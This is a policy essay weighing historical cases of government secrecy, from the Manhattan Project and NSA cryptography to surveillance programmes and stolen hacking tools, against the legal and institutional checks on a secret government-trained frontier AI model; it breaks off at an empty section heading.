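The American atomic bomb project was mostly plans on paper in late 1942, and by the summer of 1944 it employed about 125,000 people. At its peak it took about 0.4 per cent of national output a year. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) converts that share into roughly $80 billion a year for the economy of 2020, which is close to the current budget request for the whole National Intelligence Program. The top AI developers raised more than twice that sum in the first quarter of 2026, although Levin and Maas had thought such a project would be beyond the means of private companies.

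The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, in the prices of the time, and most of the money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, at $1.19 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, at $390 million. The design laboratory at Los Alamos cost $74 million, or about 4 per cent of the total.

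Contractors did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. The Energy Department's system of contractor-run laboratories grew out of these arrangements. Private firms also built and managed the workers' towns, including Oak Ridge, which had about 75,000 residents by 1945, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* So a state can own a secret programme even if its own employees lack the necessary skills.

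General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let workers know only what their own job required. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* cites the historian Alexandra Levy's estimate that more than 600,000 people were involved. Most of them never knew they were working on a bomb. This secrecy was dangerous at Oak Ridge, where the physicist Emilio Segrè found staff handling uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them one was possible. At Los Alamos, where the project most needed new ideas, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole problem together.

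Very few elected officials knew about the Manhattan Project. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, and their colleagues approved the money without knowing what it was for. As a senator, Harry Truman tried to look into the spending until the secretary of war asked him to stop. He got his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

Scientists who objected could do so only through internal channels, and they did not succeed. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck recommended demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited place first, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war. In July another physicist, Leo Szilard, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking Truman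 not to use the bomb unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos, and Groves held it up. Truman might well have ignored it, but he apparently never saw it.

Szilard himself had helped to start the secrecy. Before the government took any interest, he urged fellow physicists not to publish their work on fission, for fear that Nazi Germany would use it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also says that physicists, not generals, began scientific secrecy.

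Despite the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and other spies at Los Alamos passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord argues from this case that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A laboratory that postponed its safety research until just before it reached powerful AI would then have very little time to do it.

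In 1946 Congress passed a law that moved the programme from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The law also made information about nuclear weapons "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1979 a court used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources. The injunction ended once a newspaper had printed similar material. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes the law as a precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, but the *Progressive* case suggests that it works badly for ideas that outsiders can figure out themselves.

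Civilian control didn't make the programme open either. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then for the Atomic Energy Commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. In 1947 a commission official advised keeping such experiments secret because they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the details came out in 1993, when the newspaper reporter Eileen Welsome identified the patients.

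How much of this applies to AI depends first on how well researchers understand the goal. By 1942 physicists could list the remaining problems in building a bomb, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and different teams could work on them at once. Levin and Maas argue that ten or a hundred times as much money would not have produced a bomb in 1935, because nobody would have known what to spend it on. They cite the Strategic Computing Initiative as a case where the US government funded AI too early. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on the programme from 1983 to 1993. It was pursuing machine intelligence when researchers had only a primitive idea of what that would involve.

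The difference has shrunk since 2020. Levin and Maas suggested that a sudden, large increase in a laboratory's funding would be a sign that it had learned how to turn money into progress, and such increases have since happened. An agency that wanted to reproduce last year's model would have something like the roadmap the Manhattan Project had in 1942. But Groves could stop once he had a working bomb, whereas the AI frontier keeps moving.

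The larger difference is that private companies developed frontier AI before governments did. The wartime government controlled the uranium and had no commercial rival for the physicists, whose knowledge had few other uses. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that critics of the comparison often cite private companies' lead in AI and the technology's wide civilian use. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a state can secretly build a huge industry from almost nothing, but weak evidence that it can overtake an existing one.

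### Secret cryptography

For most of the Cold War, the NSA controlled American cryptography almost as tightly as the Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear weapons. It later lost that control, partly because secrecy had left good ideas unused.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies had to deliver enormous numbers of keys safely. James Ellis, who worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, assumed like everyone else that the shared secret was unavoidable. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report about a scheme in which the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that only the receiver can hear the message. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he wondered in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work that way, and that he proved within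 minutes that it could in theory. He wrote this up for GCHQ in 1970.

He left the practical method to colleagues because his number theory was weak. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another two months later. A second scheme of Williamson's is simple enough to do by hand:

- Both people agree, in public, on a base and a modulus, say 5 and 23.
- One secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8.
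- The other secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
- Each raises the number received to their own secret power. The remainders of 19⁶ and 8¹⁵ are both 2, so both people now have the same key.

An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to work out the key from them on an ordinary computer.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the same scheme in November 1976. The following April, three academics at MIT published a close relative of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. An NSA official had already written a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret". GCHQ kept its own work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre.

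GCHQ was about seven years ahead of outside researchers on the idea of public-key cryptography and three or four years ahead on the methods, with three people and no special equipment. It did little with the lead, and the people who most needed the invention were outside the agency and didn't know it existed. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British found the mathematics but missed its significance, because soldiers, unlike online shoppers, rarely need to send secrets to strangers. He goes too far in saying that they never saw it as a way to manage keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But they didn't think of digital signatures, and according to Schneier the first military device to use public-key methods arrived only in the 1980s.

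The NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a better test of how secrecy affects people's ability to find errors. In the 1970s the US government chose a cipher designed by IBM to protect its unclassified data. IBM's early version had a 128-bit key, but the final version had a 56-bit key. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try. Outsiders suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher or built in a secret way to break it, and IBM would not explain the cipher's design.

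The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) but had not tampered with the design. Coppersmith, who helped design DES, later explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 IBM's team knew of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis, and had built the cipher to resist it. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack to other countries. Academics rediscovered it only around 1990, so for some 16 years the closed community knew about a class of faults that everyone else was missing.

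The outside critics were right about key length. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key in a day. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in less than three days. The NSA's internal history, declassified decades later, records that the agency had pushed for a key of only 48 bits and settled for 56. So the agency had strengthened the cipher against an attack that others might discover but kept the key short enough for anyone with a very large computer to find, and no outsider could have worked out which of the two it was doing.

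In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but attach to each call a copy of its key that the government could unlock with a warrant. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, in secret. To reassure the public, the government let five well-known cryptographers examine Skipjack. The reviewers concentrated on the NSA's own design and evaluation process, according to Biham, Biryukov and Shamir. The NSA also gave sample hardware to Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, asking only that he experiment with it and agreeing that he could publish. He found the important flaw, which was outside the cipher and let a user keep the strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless, as he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011).

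The New York Times reported the story on its front page in June 1994, about 14 months after Clipper was announced. The government replied that the system still met its basic objective (NIST 1994). Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway, because it required expensive hardware when software was making encryption almost free. Still, in a few months of experiments he found a flaw the designers had missed, and he could do so only because the agency lent him the equipment.

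Skipjack was declassified on 24 June 1998. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) describes how outside cryptographers, after several hours' work, found a way to break a version with half of the cipher's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. The designers, working in secret, had done competent work, but the public had no way to know that for five years.

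The agencies had lost their monopoly on cryptography by the time the government replaced DES, its encryption standard. It held an open contest that drew 15 entries from 10 countries, and chose a Belgian design after two years of public attempts to break the entries (Schneier, *The Legacy of DES*). In 2003 the NSA approved that cipher for top-secret information. But the NSA still influenced standards in secret. A 2006 federal standard included a random-number generator that the NSA had designed, and two Microsoft researchers showed the next year that it could hide a back door. The government withdrew the generator in 2014, after leaked documents implicated the NSA.

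Cryptography is a poor guide to the cost of AI. Ellis and his colleagues needed only pencil and paper, so their success suggests that an agency could discover a better training method in secret, but it is little evidence of whether the agency could train a frontier model. AI is also harder for outsiders to test. They can attack a cipher on paper because it has a short, exact description, whereas a language model has none, so they would need long access to the running model. The more an agency values a model, the less likely it is to lend it out the way the NSA lent Blaze its cards.

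### Surveillance programmes and stolen tools

Surveillance programmes, unlike cryptography, had almost no outsiders who could check the agencies' work. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. It found that from 1945 three telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of telegrams entering and leaving the United States, without warrants. The NSA had also kept watch lists that included more than a thousand Americans, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War. The CIA had opened over 200,000 letters. The FBI had tried to disrupt political groups and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

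These programmes came to light through a burglary and the press as much as through official checks. Activists broke into an FBI office in Pennsylvania in 1971 and mailed its files to newspapers. Seymour Hersh's December 1974 report in The New York Times on the CIA's domestic spying prompted the Senate inquiry. That inquiry either missed or withheld the fact that the NSA's watch list had included Senator Church, who led it, and the public learned this only in 2013.

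Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps. In October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the court. Several insiders objected, and in March 2004 senior Justice Department officials were ready to resign over part of the programme before Bush changed it. The public learned of the warrantless wiretapping only in December 2005, when The New York Times reported it after holding the story for more than a year at the government's request.

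From 2006 the secret court approved one part of the programme, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the court's orders in June 2013. Documents the government released afterwards showed that the court had not understood what it was approving. In early 2009 the NSA was checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the court's standard of suspicion. The agency took more than two years to discover and report the error, and explained that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. This system was a database with written rules, which is far easier to inspect than a trained model.

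The programme was also less useful than officials had claimed. A federal privacy board reported in 2014 that it could not identify a single case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year. Secrecy had limited scrutiny of whether the programme worked as well as whether it was legal.

The NSA could not always protect what it built. From August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, apparently after a warning from the agency, and the group published the tool a month later. In May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's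 files and demands payment. The United States blamed North Korea for the attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to turn patients away.

Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. The security company Symantec later found that Chinese hackers had used versions of some of them by March 2016, at least a year before the release. The hackers may have captured them from an NSA attack. So the agency may have lost control of its tools well before the public knew they existed.

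These tools resemble a model's weights more closely than anything else in this history. They were files, and whoever copied them could use them at once, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors after its spies had delivered the bomb's design. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so their theft over a network is easier to spot than the theft of these tools, although an NSA contractor arrested in 2016 had carried home some 50 terabytes of files over two decades. Microsoft could limit the damage from EternalBlue with an update, but nobody can issue an update that stops a stolen model from working.

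### Which secrets come out

| Secret | Began | Became public | Delay in years | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Truman announced it after Hiroshima |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1993, for most details | 48 | A reporter traced the patients |
| GCHQ's public-key methods | 1970 | 1997 | 27 | GCHQ announced them, long after academics had found them |
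| Reasons for the DES design | 1974 | 1994 | 20 | An IBM designer explained them, after academics had published the attack |
| Clipper's flaw | 1993 | 1994 | 1 | An outside researcher tested the hardware |
| Collection of telegrams | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | The press and congressional investigators |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Officials talked to reporters |
| Court orders for phone records | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | A contractor leaked one |
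| EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | 5 or more | Whoever had obtained it published it |

The median time to emerge in this table is seven years, which is almost certainly too low an estimate for secret programmes in general because the table omits those that are still secret. For example, a programme from 2001 that will take 40 years to emerge can't be in the table yet.

The public record probably under-represents the agencies' successes. Ellis wrote that his profession normally reveals a secret only when there is clearly nothing more to gain from keeping it. GCHQ's methods met that test because academics had found the same ones. An invention that nobody outside has rediscovered would therefore still be secret. The NSA has sometimes claimed that it had public-key cryptography before the academics did, and Schneier notes that outsiders can't tell whether this is true. In 2008, after a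 request from a private research group, the agency declassified much of its Cold War history, with major redactions. The Wall Street Journal's headline, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008), described the spies' successes as redacted.

Some failures are also missing from the public record. Abuses tend to surface because they have victims or because someone inside finds them intolerable. A laboratory that spent three years and several billion dollars on a mediocre language model would have no victims and no such insider, and its managers could hide the cost in a classified budget. These cases therefore show that agencies can be years ahead and can hide serious wrongdoing for decades, but we can't use them to estimate how often either happens.

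They also suggest that a project on the scale of frontier pretraining may be easier to hide than assumed. The Manhattan Project was far bigger, and most Americans knew nothing of it for three years. Wartime censorship helped conceal it, but it still left traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Levin and Maas expected that a secret American or Chinese push for advanced AI would also start persistent rumours, because researchers in the field talk to each other so much. A modern agency would also have to account for its chips and electricity, though it might not need to hide the site. Groves built whole towns in plain view and concealed only their purpose, and the Pentagon has already asked Congress for the data centres.

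## Who could oversee a classified model programme

Many people can question a company that trains a frontier model, but few of them have much power over it. An agency that trained one in secret would answer to fewer people, who have stronger legal rights to information. But the president can dismiss some of these overseers, and they employ few engineers.

| Check | A company training a frontier model | An agency training one in secret |
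|---|---|---|
| Safety laws | California and the EU demand disclosure and incident reports; New York will from January 2027 | The president's memoranda and internal policy; state and EU rules do not apply |
| Outside testing | Voluntary, by federal testers and hired evaluators | No public rule demands it |
| Courts | Users, rivals, states and shareholders can sue and obtain documents | Few people can prove harm, and the government can withhold evidence |
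| Legislators | They can summon executives but get few regular reports | A few committees have a right to reports, in secret |
| Funders | Investors and customers can leave | Congress votes the money, mostly in classified budgets |
| Staff who object | They can resign and speak, within confidentiality agreements | They can go to an inspector general or Congress; giving secrets to the press is a crime |
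| Press and researchers | Anyone can buy access and test the product | They depend on leaks and declassified papers |

### The checks on companies

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like Anthropic. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws rely on disclosure, and neither requires a developer to get the state's permission to train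 or release a model. Illinois legislators took up frontier-model bills in 2026.

The EU's AI Act is stricter. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and offers it in Europe must normally test it, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

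US federal testing of AI models depends on the developer's consent. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out some frontier companies. Such testing can still find faults. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with discovering security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company said it fixed within one business day.

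Six companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls. When they met officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. No similar public commitment covers a government laboratory.

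Companies face pressure from private parties too. Judges can order them to hand over internal documents, and shareholders in a listed company such as Anthropic can sue if it misleads them about serious risks. California's law also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger.

These checks still leave large gaps. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says Congress should ask AI companies under oath which models they are training now, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. If Congress has to ask, it isn't getting basic facts about the industry under existing laws.

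### How a secret programme escapes them

States cannot regulate federal agencies unless Congress clearly consents. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a federally owned plant run by a contractor. So if Livermore trained a frontier model on El Capitan, California could not make the laboratory report its accidents. California's law also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

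Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. It covers both a company's military product and a model that a European defence ministry trains for itself. If a police force later used the ministry's model to investigate ordinary burglaries, the Act would apply to that new use. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change, because the Act would not have required the ministry to register or document the model.

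Classification keeps out most of the remaining outsiders. The executive order on classified information forbids officials from classifying information merely to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. But a list of a model's weaknesses would help an enemy attack it, so officials could have a good reason to classify the test results that overseers most need.

Even people with a top-secret clearance need separate approval to enter a special access programme. The Pentagon must normally notify the congressional defence committees 30 days before it starts such a programme, and report on it each year. For the most sensitive programmes, the defence secretary can waive the usual report and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

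The president can also limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house and the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee. Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad, so training a model would not normally qualify. But the Bush White House used similarly narrow briefings for its warrantless wiretapping. After one in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. A senator briefed this way on a secret frontier model would have the same problem with a harder subject.

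The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask for federal records, but it exempts classified material and anything that another law protects. Agencies may also refuse to say whether a record exists. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, notes that laws of this kind generally don't apply to contractors. Much of the paperwork at a contractor-run laboratory could therefore be out of reach even if it isn't classified.

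People who sue can face the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established it in 1953, in a case that three widows brought after a military plane crashed. The court did not read the accident report before letting the Air Force keep it secret. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment on board. A case brought by a person harmed by an agency's model might fail before the privilege came up, because she would first have to prove that the agency had used the model on her.

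Staff inside the programme would have a legal way to object. An intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. However, the law excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and an agency might say that an engineer who thinks a model is too unreliable to deploy is only expressing such a difference. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine for weeks, after the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern under the law.

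### The overseers who would remain

| Body | Powers over a model programme | Technical staff | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House and Senate intelligence committees | A right to information on intelligence activities; subpoenas; influence over budgets | A few dozen staff each, few of them engineers | Democrats take charge in January |
| Inspectors general | Access to their agency's records and staff, though agency heads can stop some inquiries | Mainly auditors and investigators | Weakened by the president's dismissals in January 2025 |
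| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Access to secrets, but only on counterterrorism | A small staff | Lost its quorum in January 2025; members lack protection from dismissal |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Approves the rules for some surveillance data | Judges, who can call in outside experts | No general power over AI |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audits programmes for Congress; cannot sue to obtain intelligence records | The strongest of the five, with a large science and technology team | Its head's 15-year term ended in December 2025 |

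By law, the intelligence committees must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. They would almost certainly learn of an attempt to pretrain a frontier model, because an agency would need billions of dollars and the committees see the classified budget. Retraining an open-weight model would cost too little to appear in that budget. The committees would learn of it only if the agency told them, and an agency might not do so if it regarded the retraining as routine computer work.

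Inspectors general are better placed to find such a project, since they work inside the agencies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Pentagon and the Energy Department. In September a judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again. An inspector general who criticises a programme the president favours could therefore be dismissed too.

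The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has examined AI before, in a review of facial recognition at airports. It lost its quorum in January 2025, when the president fired its Democratic members. One of them, Edward Felten, is a computer scientist whose expertise would be hard to replace. According to The Record, the board could not start or finish any project without a quorum, but its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

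Felten and a colleague sued and won, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. According to Bloomberg Law, the appeals court found that the law creating the board does not explicitly limit the president's power to remove members. The judges then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot stop a president from firing the heads of most independent agencies, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a campaign group. The president could therefore dismiss members of even a full board for investigating his agencies.

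The surveillance court would have a say if an agency trained a model on data from surveillance that the court supervises. Deeks expects the judges to ask what data an AI system learned from and how often it makes mistakes. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that they would ask unprompted and suggests that Congress require the government to tell them. The court already reviews the ground rules for a programme that targeted nearly 300,000 foreigners abroad in 2024, so it could examine AI at the same time. But the NSA gathers much of its foreign intelligence under an executive order, and it needs no approval from the court to collect that data or train a model on it.

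Britain gives judges a more direct role. Its intelligence agencies need a judicial commissioner's approval to keep large sets of personal data. In 2024 Parliament relaxed the procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the government wanted to let the agencies train AI on it. British judges can question some training data that the agencies have bought or downloaded, which no American court routinely does.

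The GAO probably has the most suitable experts, but it needs Congress to request their work. In 2008 David Walker, then head of the GAO, told senators that it still had space at the NSA but did not use it because nobody in Congress was requesting work there.

### Deeks's two black boxes

Deeks, who has also worked as a White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes secret agencies much harder to hold to account. The agencies are the first black box, because outsiders cannot see what they decide or why. AI is the second, because even the officials who use it often can't trace how it reached its answer.

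Deeks starts with the government's own lawyers, who do most to keep secret operations legal. A lawyer can ask an analyst why he thinks a house belongs to a terrorist, but will find it harder to learn which factors an algorithm weighted. The lawyer may also be unable to find out whether the training data included messages that the government collected without a required warrant. She expects power to shift to engineers, who make choices with legal consequences while designing the system.

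Officials may not understand the tools well enough to judge them. The staff of a national commission on AI interviewed many officials who admitted that they did not understand basic concepts. Deeks also predicts "double unaccountability" when something goes wrong. The public often can't tell whether the CIA or the Pentagon carried out a drone strike. With AI involved, even investigators with full access may disagree about whether to blame the data, the developer or the user.

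Building models in-house would ease some of these problems. Deeks says it is hard to trace the data that government engineers use and harder still to trace a contractor's, so an agency's lawyers would find this easier if the engineers worked for the agency. Building in-house would also make one organisation responsible for the data, the training and the use. Deeks mentions that Volvo has accepted responsibility in advance for accidents involving its self-driving cars. An agency could more easily do the same for its own model than for OpenAI's.

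But in-house development would also exclude some of the outsiders she relies on. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay summarising the book, she hopes that technology companies, foreign allies and state governments can restrain the executive, because the executive needs their help and they sometimes know its secrets. An agency that trains its own model no longer needs an AI company's help.

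Her main remedy, according to *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), is a law modelled on the one for covert action. The president would have to personally approve high-risk uses of AI, and agencies would have to report them to Congress. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff, a review process across the executive branch, and an independent expert board. She is sceptical of international agreements because they would be hard to enforce.

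Patel, who works at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, agrees with Deeks about the problem but questions the main remedy. The covert-action law is built around separate operations that officials can list. An AI system that helps run a battlefield may operate continuously, and Congress would have to define which of its thousands of outputs must be reported. She also doubts that members and their staff could evaluate what they received. Her first objection is weaker for training. A pretraining run has a start date, a budget and a measurable amount of computing, so Congress could require notice of any run above a threshold such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP. Retraining an existing model would still fall below that threshold unless the law also counted the computing used to train the original.

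Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that the law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI, if generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that agencies already use. His argument is reasonable for narrow tools, such as software that finds tanks in photographs, because an agency can check the software's answers against known images. A general-purpose model is different because staff will use it for tasks that nobody has tested. Overseers would also have to establish that the model is accurate before relying on his argument.

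Deeks told the same panel that she had become more pessimistic about companies as a check, because they seemed less interested in ethics than when she began writing. Anthropic's refusal a few months later is evidence that a company can still act as a check, though the Pentagon's response may deter others.

### What NSPM-11 changed

The Biden administration published detailed rules alongside NSM-25. The rules prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and from removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. They also barred intelligence reports based only on AI output unless the reports carried a warning to readers, a rule that would have applied to the CIA's AI-written report of 2026. Other uses counted as "high-impact" and needed risk assessments, testing and human oversight. Patel adds that agencies had to list their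 high-impact systems every year, and that their oversight staff had to publish as much of their annual reports as they could.

NSPM-11 rescinded these rules along with NSM-25. In their place, section 2(d) bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Because the ban covers development, it applies to any model that an agency trains. Commanders and heads of agencies are responsible for compliance, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. It sets out how agencies should terminate the contracts of companies that break its policies, but sets no penalty for officials who break them.

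In NSPM-11, the White House argues that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents hampered agencies' adoption of AI, and that the public trusts the military because of its "unbroken chain of command and accountability". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also promises clear lines of accountability. This view of responsibility is coherent, because a general who knows she will answer for a system's mistakes has a reason to test it, whereas a long checklist can let everyone involved say they followed the procedure.

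In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), published four days after the signing, EPIC objects that the new memorandum asks agencies to respect rights without explaining how, and doesn't replace the earlier list of prohibited uses or the safeguards for high-impact ones. EPIC also criticises the phrase "privacy and civil liberties of American citizens", because privacy law and the Constitution protect many non-citizens too. A presidential memorandum can't repeal those protections, but staff who rely on its wording might overlook them.

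Some of the lost rules may have returned. Section 3(c) ordered a new governance policy, with reporting requirements, by early September. The policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules already require testing and human oversight for high-impact AI. The classified annex could contain further limits or exceptions. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, so the public may not be able to tell how much of the old framework survives.

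Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, were less critical than EPIC in their separate comments for *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approves of holding commanders responsible but doubts that people will trust this White House to do it, since it has acted as if executive power had no limits. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, asks whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful surveillance. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and pay for independent evaluation.

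Nguyen's question would matter more for a model built in-house, because no supplier's contract would limit its use. If the NSA trained one, usually only its own lawyers and the Justice Department's would interpret the word "unlawful".

### Who would test an agency's model

NSPM-11 leaves testing largely to the agencies that use AI. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the NSA, write the standard test methods. The memorandum does not assign anyone outside the security agencies to carry out the tests.

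President Trump gave the NSA its role in testing companies' models on 2 June, in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Officials must develop a secret benchmark of how well models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. In August the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies had joined, according to DiMolfetta.

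Participation is voluntary, but the government can pressure developers in other ways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

The NSA is well qualified to judge whether a model is good at hacking. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers and could use such a model itself. If it trained its own frontier model, its director would both run the laboratory and decide how capable a model must be to need special scrutiny.

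Executive Order 14409 would probably not cover that model, because it invites developers to submit models they plan to release, and the NSA would not plan to release its model. The order's benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so it would not detect a model that reveals the names of secret sources or gives commanders confident but wrong advice.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could in principle provide better oversight by testing a language model that the Pentagon had trained. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons, and the office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025, however, Hegseth cut it to about 45 staff, roughly half its previous size, and they also have to cover ships, aircraft and missiles.

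CAISSI has more relevant experience, but it would need an invitation, cleared staff and somewhere secure to work. An agency could also copy the peer review used for nuclear weapons, in which scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's designs and each laboratory has a professional reason to find the other's mistakes. Both laboratories answer to the energy secretary, so this kind of review would help more with technical errors than with a model that served an improper purpose.

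### The intelligence chief's second job

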